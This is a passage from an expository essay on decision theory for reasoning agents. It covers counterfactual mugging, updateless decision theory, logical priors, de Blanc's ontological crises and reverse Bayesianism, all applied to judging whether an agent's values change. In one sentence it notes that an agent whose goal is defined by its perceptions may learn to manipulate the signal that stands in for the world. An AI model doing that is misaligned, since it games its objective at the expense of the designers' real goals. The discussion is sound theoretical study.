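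A larger drift is possible if an agent restarts its reasoning each time. Pettigrew discusses a case by Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people judge a series of hypotheses from the same evidence, each by a different method. On each hypothesis, nine agree and are right, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time. Pettigrew suggests imagining the other nine as one's own future selves.

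Suppose the agent has just concluded that a hypothesis is true, so its credence is 0.9. If the agent is in the majority, eight of the nine later selves will agree with it. If it is the odd one out, none will. The chance that a randomly chosen later self agrees is therefore 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. That self's credence will be 0.9 if it agrees and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the expected later credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The agent can predict that its credence will fall from 0.9 to 0.74 on average, even though all its selves reason well.

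The fall occurs because each later self ignores today's conclusion. Suppose the agent instead learned the later self's opinion and combined it with its own. Its credence would rise to 1 if the two agreed, because it would then know it was in the majority, and would be 0.5 if they disagreed. Its expected credence is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which matches its present credence. So when an agent seems to foresee a drift, the assessor should also ask what the agent would believe now if it knew its later opinion. If that removes the discrepancy, the drift is not evidence of a change of values.

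The agent itself must also be able to make the prediction. An assessor who has already calculated the digit knows that the agent's valuation of the box will rise to 200, but this is not evidence about the agent's values. The agent also needs time to work out its expected later valuation, so it may miss a drift that is obvious to a better reasoner. Even a logical inductor is only guaranteed to eliminate predictable changes in the long run.

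An assessor can avoid some of these problems by studying many similar decisions. For example, an agent might value each of 100 boxes at 180 before calculating, with the contents of each box depending on a different digit. If its credences are accurate and its utilities stay fixed, its later valuations should average about 180. Each will be 200 or 0, and chance will typically move the average by about 6 in either direction. An average of 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The agent might have been overconfident about the digits, so the assessor should check how many of the boxes held $200. If 90 did, the agent has probably come to value the money less.

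### Asking whether the agent would approve of the thinking

I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 says that an agent should never expect free information to make its choice worse. Let a be the option the agent would choose now, and let a′ be the one it would choose after learning a result E. The proof has three steps:

1. After learning E, the agent picks the option that is then best, so V(a′ given E) is at least V(a given E).
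2. This is true of every result. Multiplying both sides by P(E) and adding up the results shows that the expected value of choosing later is at least Σ P(E) × V(a given E).
3. By the averaging formula, that sum is V(a), the value of choosing now.

The agent expects to gain from calculating first if some result with a credence above 0 would make another option strictly better. In the box example, calculating the digit first raises the expected value from $180 to $190, so the calculation is worth up to $10.

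Pettigrew extends the theorem to logical facts. The proof requires only a list of possible results, and it works the same way whether the agent would narrow the list by looking or by calculating. The agent may have no credence in some of the results, so Pettigrew considers every assignment of weights to the agent's personally possible worlds that fits the credences it does have. The theorem holds for each assignment, but the size of the gain can vary.

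For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in each of two mathematical claims, A and B, but hasn't assigned a credence to "A and B". It can have $80 for certain or a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. A calculation would reveal whether A and B are both true. If they are, the agent will take the ticket and gain an extra $20. Otherwise it will take the $80. The probability that both are true could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, so the calculation is worth between $8 and $14. By Pettigrew's standard, the agent must do the calculation if it costs less than $8, since it is then worthwhile on every possible assignment of probabilities. If it costs $10, it is worthwhile on only some assignments, so he would not fault the agent for skipping it.

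Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem for accuracy. If inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), the agent with credence 0.9 that the box holds $200 expects an inaccuracy of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Finding the digit would reduce this to 0. So the agent has some reason to calculate even if no choice depends on the answer, though how much it should give up to do so depends on how much it cares about accuracy. For an agent that could reason instantly and without using any resources, these results support requiring logical omniscience, but not knowledge of every empirical fact, because observation would still use resources.

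Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used the value of computation (the expected net gain from calculating before acting) to decide which calculations an AI program should run. Their approach assumes that utility stays fixed, because the same utility function has to score both the choice the agent would make now and the one it would make after calculating. A positive value of computation therefore cannot show that an agent's utilities will stay the same.

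To use Good's theorem as a test, the assessor has to drop that assumption. They ask the agent to predict what it will actually choose after each result, allowing for any change in what it wants, and to score those choices by its present utilities. In the partial calculation, an agent with fixed utilities would take the box after either result, so it expects 180 whether or not it calculates. Now suppose the agent foresees that calculating will make it value $200 at only 150. If its credence falls to 0.6, the box will be worth 90 to it, so it expects to take the $100, even though the box would still be worth 120 by its present utilities. It therefore expects 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 200 = 175 if it calculates first, and would pay up to $5 to avoid a free calculation. An agent that expected only to learn would not pay to avoid it if the conditions of the theorem held.

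This test can miss a change that makes no difference to the agent's choices. After doing the full calculation, the same agent will take the box if it holds $200, which the agent will then value at 150, and the $100 if the box is empty. The agent expects 190 by its present utilities, so it approves of the calculation even though it knows it will care less about $200 afterward.

Approval can also be a sign that the agent wants its values to change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He is sure he will if he spends time with his friend Gail, so if he approves of seeing more of Gail, he approves of a change in his own values. An assessor should therefore ask an agent why it approves of the thinking. Giang would cite his future values, while the agent in front of the box would say it wanted to know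 the digit.

The opposite error is possible because an agent may refuse a free calculation that would change only its beliefs. Good's theorem assumes that learning affects what happens only through the agent's own later choice. If other people respond to what the agent knows, knowing more can leave it worse off.

### Is every change of preference a change of information?

All three tests assume that values can change separately from beliefs. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists never need to assume this. They proposed that tastes are stable, and tried to explain addiction, the effects of advertising and changing fashions without any change in tastes. For example, people may wear different clothes from year to year because they always want social distinction, and last year's clothes no longer provide it.

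Some cases fit this approach well. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks on Monday which to deliver on Friday, this person should ask for chocolate. All week they want the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that gives it changes. Similarly, someone might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved.

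It is harder to say what stays constant for Aneri, who is choosing between working as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions. If she joins the police, she expects to come to value conformity much more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. One could say that she always wants to be in situations she approves of at the time. Pettigrew accepts that this theory is coherent, but objects that it would require Aneri to join the police, however much the job changed her, because the job would satisfy her later values slightly better. The theory gives no weight to what she cares about now.

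His other objection concerns Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She knows that she won't much value the work of writing it and will stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. If all that counts is whether she gets what she wants at each moment, she gains nothing by writing it. But it is surely reasonable to work towards something you value, even if you will value it less later.

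Another way to treat changes of value as changes of belief is to regard values as estimates of how good things objectively are, as in Effie's case. People sometimes talk this way, as when new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. Pettigrew rejects the view as a general account because it depends on an extreme objectivism, on which exactly one utility function is correct. The view is much more plausible for an agent whose designer has given it a formula to evaluate, because the formula has one correct value.

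The economist Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if nothing the agent could learn would change it. Bradley doubts that people generally have such a permanent core of preferences, because even wealth, good looks and health would be undesirable if they made others envious enough to kill. These examples show that ordinary preferences depend on beliefs. They are weaker evidence against intrinsic preferences between fully described outcomes, such as being wealthy and safe or being wealthy and in danger, although few people could describe everything that matters to them in such detail.

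Bradley (*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, 2009) separates three kinds of explanation for preference change. The simplest uses only new information, as when the agent learns the digit and revalues the box. A broader model also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, which could cover the person who drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 without new data. The most general model allows fundamental desires to change as well, so it could describe an agent that comes to value $200 at 150. Bradley (*The kinematics of belief and desire*, 2007) treats preference change as judgement and making up one's mind, rather than the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires. Grüne-Yanoff (*Preference change and conservatism*, 2011) objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change.

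The argument for attributing every change in choice to information is that it stops people from inventing a change of taste whenever a choice puzzles them, but they can invent hidden beliefs just as easily to keep tastes constant. Thinking can also change preferences in ways its results don't justify. An agent might spend weeks calculating a digit and end up caring less about money, even though nothing it learned about the digit was relevant to what money could buy.

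An assessor can settle some of these disputes by requiring anyone who proposes an informational explanation to name the belief that changed and show independently that it did. In the health example, $200 was worth only 150 to the agent. A change in belief explains this only if the agent's credence that it was in poor health rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and its bets on its own health should show the same rise. If the bets still reflect a credence of 0.2, that explanation fails, and a change in the agent's utilities becomes more likely.

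## Deciding whether earlier plans bind after a calculation is finished

When the agent in front of the box calculates the digit and changes its choice, its earlier self would have approved, because it wanted the money and the digit was all it didn't know. But an agent can finish a calculation and then do something its earlier self would have paid to prevent, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

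### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

A reliable predictor offers an agent a deal that depends on a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor will give the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 if asked. The agent later calculates that the digit is odd, and the predictor asks for the money.

This is the logical version of counterfactual mugging. The original uses a coin toss, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as a basic motivating problem for the theory that agents should act as they would have committed to act. The agent chooses between policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything it might learn. If its utility is linear in money, it values the policy of paying at 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 before it calculates.

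| | Credence that the digit is odd | Value of paying when asked | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calculating | 0.5 | 4,950 | 0 |
| After calculating | 1 | −100 | 0 |

The calculation has reversed the agent's ranking of the two policies. Its utility function is still the amount of money, and the same formula gives −100 with the new credence. The agent could not have predicted which way its valuation would move, because the two possible results, 10,000 and −100, average to the 4,950 it started with. An assessor who compared conditional values or looked for a predictable drift would correctly find no change in what the agent wants, but the earlier and later selves disagree about which credences should determine the choice of policy.

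### Acting on present beliefs or keeping to the plan

The case for refusing is that the digit is odd, so paying costs $100 and brings nothing. The $10,000 was never available, because no consistent world has a different digit in that place.

The case for paying starts from the agent's position before the calculation. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an agent that cannot calculate the digit but has to write a program that can. The program will face the predictor, and the agent will receive the program's winnings or bear its losses. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. If the agent is willing to bet on digits at all, it will write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is odd. An agent that expects to do the calculation itself has the same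 reason to bind its later self.

This shows that the agent should bind itself if it can, but not that an agent that has failed to do so should pay. Soares and Fallenstein try to support the second claim with a case of blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent and will release the virus only if it would pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that acts on its present beliefs pays. The researcher therefore releases the virus when facing that agent, but not when facing one whose policy is to refuse.

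Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should find the best policy and then do what it prescribes for the situation. Such an agent can still use what it learns. In the box example, the best policy beforehand is to calculate the digit and take the box only if it holds $200, and the agent will still want to follow it afterwards. The two responses differ only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another.

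Blackmail is a better argument for sticking to a policy than the mugging is, because the agent that refuses blackmail is better off in the actual world. The agent that pays the predictor is $100 poorer in the only world there is. Paying looks better over many such deals. With 100 deals on different digits, about half of them even, an agent that always pays would gain about $495,000, and one that always refuses would gain nothing. But this is a reason to have the policy, and an agent that knows it faces only one deal, and that the digit is odd, can still ask why it should follow the policy.

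The earlier and later selves differ in what Soares and Fallenstein call the "optimization target", which combines an agent's preferences with its method of working out what would happen if it acted. They show that this target can change while the preferences stay the same. In their example, an agent about to be copied will then play a game against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, an agent that counts only what its actions cause would change its own program so that both copies cooperate. If it misses that chance, each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own and defects. The agent wants only to maximize its own payoff both before and after the copying.

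### When free information lowers expected value

Good's theorem about free information depends on an assumption that fails here. Suppose the predictor lets the agent either give a binding answer at once or calculate the digit first for free.

| What the agent does | Digit even | Digit odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees at once to pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Calculates, then acts on the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
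| Calculates, but keeps to the policy of paying | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |

If calculating didn't change the payoffs, it would raise the expected value to $5,000, because the agent could collect $10,000 on an even digit and refuse to pay on an odd one. But the predictor foresees the refusal and pays nothing when the digit is even. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that an option is worth the same in a given world whether or not the agent gets the information first. That assumption fails here, because agreeing is worth $10,000 on an even digit only to an agent that would pay on an odd one, and an agent that calculates and acts on the result would not pay.

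An agent of this kind would pay up to $4,950 to avoid a free calculation, so testing whether it approved of the thinking would wrongly suggest a problem with its values. An agent that keeps to its policy has no reason to avoid the calculation.

The agent can also lose by calculating what someone else will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev in 2011, in which a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human expects the agent to predict whatever they write, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best remaining option. The agent does worse because it can predict the human, who would not have dared to write 9 against a player known to be unable to foresee it.

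The agent might do better by settling on 5 regardless of what it predicts, provided the human knows this. But if the human has just as firmly settled on 9, both get nothing. So whether ignoring the result of a calculation helps the agent depends on how the other player forms their plans.

### Which state of ignorance, and what impossible outcome?

The obvious time to judge a policy for a coin toss is just before the toss. An agent thinking about a digit passes through many states of partial knowledge, and the best policy can differ between them. Paying is the better policy if the agent's credence that the digit is even is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose a partial calculation leaves the agent 99.5% sure that the digit is odd. The expected value of the policy of paying is then 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −49.50, whereas it was 4,950 at the stage before, when the agent's credence was 50%.

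Going back as far as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that had not yet worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 might accept deals that depended on this too. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws the uncomfortable conclusion that the designer would have to give the agent a permanent "logical prior", a set of starting credences in mathematical statements, and that the agent would keep paying even once the answer became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A comment under the post suggests that if a fact is simple enough for the agent to have known it from the start, the agent would never have agreed to pay, so no plan binds it. That is sensible for 2 + 2 = 4, but most calculations have no such clear starting point.

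In the logical version, it is also unclear what the predictor should do. If a coin lands heads, the predictor can run the agent's program with "tails" as input to see what the agent would have done. If the digit is even, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after calculating that it was odd, but an agent that calculates correctly will find that it is even. Another comment under the post calls the problem ill-defined for this reason.

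The predictor might alter the result inside the agent's program. One agent might accept the false digit, while another might check it by a different method and notice the discrepancy. The two could behave identically in every situation that can really occur and still receive different amounts. Most people would call that unfair. Demski and colleagues count a decision problem as fair only if success doesn't depend on features such as the details of how an agent thinks.

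In the comments, readers discuss a rule under which the predictor goes by whichever of two statements has the shorter proof. If the digit is even, "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" and "if the digit is odd, the agent refuses" are both provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. But one of them may follow quickly from the agent's program, while the other needs a long proof that the digit is even. The rule gives a sensible answer when the digit is much harder to work out than the agent's behaviour. When there is a short proof that the digit is even, both statements have short proofs, and an agent could lose the money for reasons unrelated to its policy.

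*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes another approach. Each complete theory, consistent or not, has a "quality" equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency check, and a statement has the quality of the best theory containing it. This ranks impossible statements by how nearly consistent they are, but the notes report trouble at the next step, where the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

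When an agent that judges policies by its starting credences sees how a coin landed, it learns only where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. A calculation can show what those worlds are like, or that some of them were never there. Another commenter on the post likens this to resolving uncertainty about the definition of one's own utility function, and leans towards not paying. The comparison is strongest for an agent whose goal is a formula it is still evaluating. Keeping to an early policy could then mean giving up something the formula ranks highly for something the agent once thought the formula might rank highly.

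### Garrabrant's second obstacle

The worry about impossible outcomes would matter less if it were the only difficulty. But Garrabrant, whose first obstacle was the 5-and-10 problem, constructs a game without an impossible outcome in which an agent built on a logical inductor still fails. In each round there is a fact b, equal to 0 or 1. The agent knows b, while the predictor knows almost everything else but gives each value a credence of 1/2. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

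U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 given b = 0)) / 1000

where A is the number it takes and Q is the predictor's credence that it would take 5 if b were 0. The agent therefore earns a large bonus when b is 1 if the predictor expects it to take 5 when b is 0. Leaving out the division by 1000, the results are:

| Agent | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows b and always takes 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
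| Knows b and takes 5 only if b is 0 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Doesn't know b and always takes 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |

An agent that compares its two actions after learning b almost always takes 10. When b is 0, taking 5 gets it 5 less than taking 10 and earns no bonus. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what it would do if b were 0, which its present action doesn't affect. So it averages 10, while an agent that never learned b could average 55. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who want to hide that they sometimes have secrets must be equally guarded when they have nothing to hide, even if this is awkward, and poker players face the same problem.

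Before it learns b, the agent would want to commit to taking 5 when b is 0. For ordinary observations, a known remedy is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent uses its prior, the credences it had before observing anything, to choose its whole policy, and then follows that policy. But according to Garrabrant, nobody knows how to combine updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no comparable prior to go back to. Its early credences need not contain sensible expectations about what the agent will later calculate or how it should respond.

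### Partial repairs

*Open problem* takes the argument for ignoring observations when choosing a policy and applies it to the results of computations. It calls for a "thin" logical prior, roughly a set of credences that takes little calculation to form but is good enough for choosing how to respond to later results.

One candidate was the universal inductor, a market in infinite strings of digits that conditions on theorems as they are proved. Its prices before any conditioning look like a prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the resulting agent is updateless about the wrong thing. It remains uncertain about which logical theory holds, but not about what particular computations will output. Even if a theorem is withheld from the market, a trader can still calculate the relevant digit and bet on it.

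*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a less ambitious method. The agent runs its logical inductor briefly, uses those early credences to choose a policy, and only then thinks for longer and applies it. In the mugging, if the early credence that the digit is even is near 1/2, the agent chooses to pay and later does so. The method gives the desired answer in many problems, but Demski calls it "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. The designer must also decide when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, the policy may be foolish because the inductor's market is still chaotic. The agent must also choose before it knows the digit. In a comment, Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier stage of the inductor could decide the timing, but that stage would need to be reliable as well.

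Deferring to an earlier self is also difficult because that self cannot have considered everything. A list of responses to every combination of results from 20 yes-or-no calculations would have more than a million entries, and working out good responses would involve further calculations with results of their own. A discussion under *UDT1.01* concludes that the earlier self's beliefs cannot be an explicit list. The later self must be able to derive reasonable answers to new questions from those beliefs, which means doing more thinking on the earlier self's behalf without using knowledge the earlier self was supposed to lack.

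Demski and colleagues have made progress on the related question of whether an updateless agent would want to change its own program. They sketch a proof that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to change its program. For any policy that rewrites the program, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, and in a fair problem the two have the same expected utility.

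For agents that choose each action separately, the proof must also assume that their choices don't fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is told which attempt it is on and has credence 0.8 that it presses red on the other one, pressing red has an expected payoff of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

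These results take the agent's prior as given. They support keeping to an earlier plan where a suitable prior exists, as with a coin, but they don't supply the prior that Garrabrant found missing for calculations. Until someone finds such a prior, whoever builds the agent has to choose the stage of thinking from which it judges its policies. Two agents with the same utility function, and the same credences about the digit at every moment, could therefore differ over whether to pay the $100. Finishing a calculation can reverse an agent's ranking of policies without changing its utility function, so an assessor who wants to know whether a refusal reveals a new goal should ask which credences the agent used to rank them.

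## Carrying a goal over to a revised world-model

In every example so far, the agent has described its world in the same terms before and after thinking. It might find out that a box was empty or that a digit was odd, but it already recognized those possibilities. Thinking can also change the terms themselves. An agent's world-model is the set of entities, states and laws it uses to describe its environment, and a goal written in the terms of one model may have no clear meaning in the next.

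### Three revisions that do more than discard worlds

The mildest revision splits a known state into finer ones. Suppose an agent that wants carbon uses a theory of the atomic nucleus it already accepts to work out that a carbon atom can have six or seven neutrons. The agent now distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-13, both of which it previously called "carbon".

An agent can also think of a possibility that was missing from its list. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) describes someone choosing between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food who has forgotten about a good, reasonably priced Mexican restaurant nearby and could remember it just by thinking.

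The most drastic revision replaces the basic entities of the model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it knows what its goal means in the new model.

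Under Pettigrew's rule for learning by reasoning, the agent discards some personally possible worlds and scales up the weights of the others. This rule covers none of these cases. Splitting carbon rules out no worlds and leaves the agent with more of them than before. Replacing atoms leaves the agent with no old worlds to scale up, because none of the old descriptions appears on the new list.

With a new possibility, the obstacle is arithmetic. The old possibilities already have a total credence of 1, so the new one, N, has to start at 0. Then for any evidence E with a credence above 0,

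P(N given E) = P(N and E) / P(E) = 0,

because "N and E" cannot be more probable than N. As Romanovskiy points out, a physicist who met general relativity for the first time would have to give it credence 0, and no observation could ever raise that.

One way out is to assume that the agent's list contained every possibility from the start, including theories nobody has yet conceived, so its awareness could never grow. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, likens such a list to the Aleph, which in a story by Jorge Luis Borges is a point that contains every other point in space. Assuming such a list is an idealisation at least as remote from real agents as logical omniscience.

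A more modest approach is to add an entry for "none of the above" and reserve some credence for it. Romanovskiy argues that an agent shouldn't put a definite number on this entry, and finds no general requirement to include it. An agent with a goal would also have to give the entry a utility, which is a further difficulty. The diner, for example, would have to decide how much they would enjoy a restaurant they hadn't thought of.

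### Two kinds of carbon

Suppose the agent valued a carbon atom at 1 and no atom at 0. It now has credence 0.99 that an ordinary carbon atom is carbon-12 and 0.01 that it is carbon-13. Its old valuation might seem to settle the new utilities. If an ordinary atom is still worth 1, the averaging formula requires

0.99 × u(carbon-12) + 0.01 × u(carbon-13) = 1

But this is one equation with two unknowns. For any number d, utilities of 1 + 0.01d for carbon-12 and 1 − 0.99d for carbon-13 satisfy it. If d is 0, the agent doesn't care which isotope it gets. If d is 1, it values carbon-12 at 1.01 and carbon-13 at 0.01.

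| | Doesn't care about the isotope | Prefers carbon-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Carbon-13 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary atom | 1 | 1 |
| Atom from an enriched source (half and half) | 1 | 0.51 |
| Enriched atom plus a bonus of 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The two sets of utilities assign the same value to ordinary atoms but different values to any action that changes the mix. Suppose someone offers to swap the agent's ordinary atom for one from a source where both isotopes are equally common, and adds a bonus worth 0.1. An agent that doesn't care about the isotope accepts, because 1.1 is more than 1, but one that prefers carbon-12 refuses.

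Before the old agent knew about isotopes, it would have valued an atom from either source at 1 and taken the bonus offered with the swap. Only utilities of 1 and 1 preserve that choice, but requiring the agent to keep every old indifference would be far too strong. Someone who is indifferent between two white pills has no reason to stay indifferent after working out that one of them is poisonous. Similarly, the old agent valued an enriched atom at 1 while it assumed that all carbon was alike, so the valuation may have depended on that assumption.

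It helps to know why the agent wanted carbon. If it wanted carbon only as an ingredient in something else, it can calculate how well each isotope would serve, and the result determines both utilities. If it valued carbon for its own sake, it has nothing further to calculate.

An assessor who compared conditional values would not detect the difference either. For ordinary atoms, the agent's value is 1 given "carbon" and 0 given "no carbon", both before and after the split, whichever utilities it adopts. To detect the difference, the assessor would have to add the isotopes to the list of claims, but the agent had no values for those before the split.

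### De Blanc's method of translation

De Blanc tried to make the translation automatic. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then senses something with probabilities that depend on the resulting state. The old and new models may have different states, but they have the same possible actions and sensations.

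The method looks for the closest thing to an exact match between the two models, using only their structure and ignoring how anyone has labelled the states:

1. Define a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. Define a second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not exactly reverse φ.
2. Use each model to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction.
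3. Check the sensations as well. The old model, applied to the translation of a new state, should give nearly the same probabilities for what the agent senses as the new model does, and vice versa.
4. Measure every mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. Adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
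5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of probabilities for sensations. The method then looks for maps that make

φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁, φT₁φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while the other locations have utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

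De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them with small adjustments. It found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and the best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which utility is the number of steps from the left end.

| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility, if the goal is the right end | Utility, if the goal is distance from the left end |
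|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal translates as most people would expect, since the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The distance goal translates less well, because the right end of the longer corridor is four steps from the left end but the translation values it at 3. Someone who wanted the agent to get as many steps away as possible would think this wrong, while someone who wanted it to get as far along as the corridor allows might be content. These two wishes were equivalent in the old model, and the map has no information about which one the designer had.

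De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old locations, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time. But the new corridor has a middle location and the old model has none, so no map through the old model could preserve it. By de Blanc's figures, the middle location returns to itself only about 28% of the time and otherwise usually becomes one of its neighbours.

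The averaging in step 5 also keeps every translated utility between the worst and best old utilities, so the method cannot represent the discovery of something better than anything in the agent's old model. In the carbon example, if both isotopes looked and behaved alike, both would correspond to "carbon" and the method would give each a utility of 1. It would give this answer because it can only reuse old values, so the answer is not evidence that the agent should be indifferent between the isotopes.

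De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to this class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous.

He also rejects the easy solution of defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, which is how Hutter's AIXI works. This avoids the crisis because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when the model changes. But designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that stands in for that world.

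De Blanc suggests that, in practice, a programmer might define the utility function on one model and translate it to a family of others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and moving from one model to another would be an ordinary change of credence. This is an attractive way to restore the division between fixed utilities and changing beliefs, but it works only for models the programmer can list in advance.

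### Credences in possibilities nobody had considered

The agent first needs a way to assign credences to models that nobody listed. In 2013 the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility but gains no evidence should keep the ratios between its old credences the same, just as conditionalization keeps the ratios between the credences that remain when possibilities are ruled out.

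Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, illustrates the problem with a friend called Jan, whose politics might be liberal, centrist or conservative. Suppose you have credence 1/3 in each, and then it occurs to you that Jan might be a leftist. If you give this new possibility a credence of 1/4, reverse Bayesianism reduces the other three to 1/4 each. If you give it 0.1, they become 0.3 each. The rule doesn't determine what credence the new possibility should get.

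You have a reason to give some credence to the possibility that Jan is a leftist. With your old credences, you would pay £1 for each of three tickets, one paying £3 if Jan is a liberal, one if Jan is a centrist and one if Jan is a conservative. You would break even if Jan is any of these and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, so you could not gain from the bets.

Pettigrew concludes from two counterexamples that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement. In one, devised by Anna Mahtani, you are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You have credence 1/2 that it is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob, so your credence that it is a tenant is also 1/2. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep the ratio between your credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" at one to one, so you have to give the other tenant credence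 0, which is absurd.

This defeats a version of the rule that applies to every basic sentence you had a credence in. A narrower version, closer to Karni and Vierø's own, applies only to the most specific possibilities on the old list. It allows "Bob" and "the landlord" to fall to 1/3 each while "a tenant" rises to 2/3.

Pettigrew's own example counts against the narrower version. Suppose you divide your credence about Jan's politics equally among three positions, including liberal and conservative, only because you know nothing that favours any of them. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. With four positions, you might reasonably give each 1/4. Your credence that Jan is liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and your credence that Jan is conservative falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so the ratio between them changes from 1:1 to 2:1. One objection is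 that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories and should split the original 1/3. Pettigrew answers that the choice of main categories is itself political and is no guide to how many people hold each position.

Pettigrew then adapts six arguments for conditionalization to growing awareness, and finds that they no longer support the same conclusion. Some place no limits on the new credences, some place very weak ones, and some require the agent to keep every old credence when it splits a possibility. Pettigrew concludes that the strict requirement holds only as long as the old credences keep their authority for the agent. People tend to abandon credences they would have set differently if they had known of the new possibility from the start. For example, realizing that Jan could be a leftist may make you reconsider your views about Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white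 rhinos are left in the wild. In Pettigrew's view, no rule of rationality determines when an old credence should lose its authority.

Romanovskiy is less pessimistic. He agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions, but he values it as the smallest change that growing awareness requires and includes it in a more general procedure for revising credences.

Whichever of them is right, these rules revise credences without changing utilities, but they can still change valuations substantially. A ticket that pays £100 if Jan is liberal was worth about £33 to you and is now worth £50, even though you have no new evidence about Jan and care about money as much as before. An assessor who checked only for new evidence might wrongly conclude that your desires had changed.

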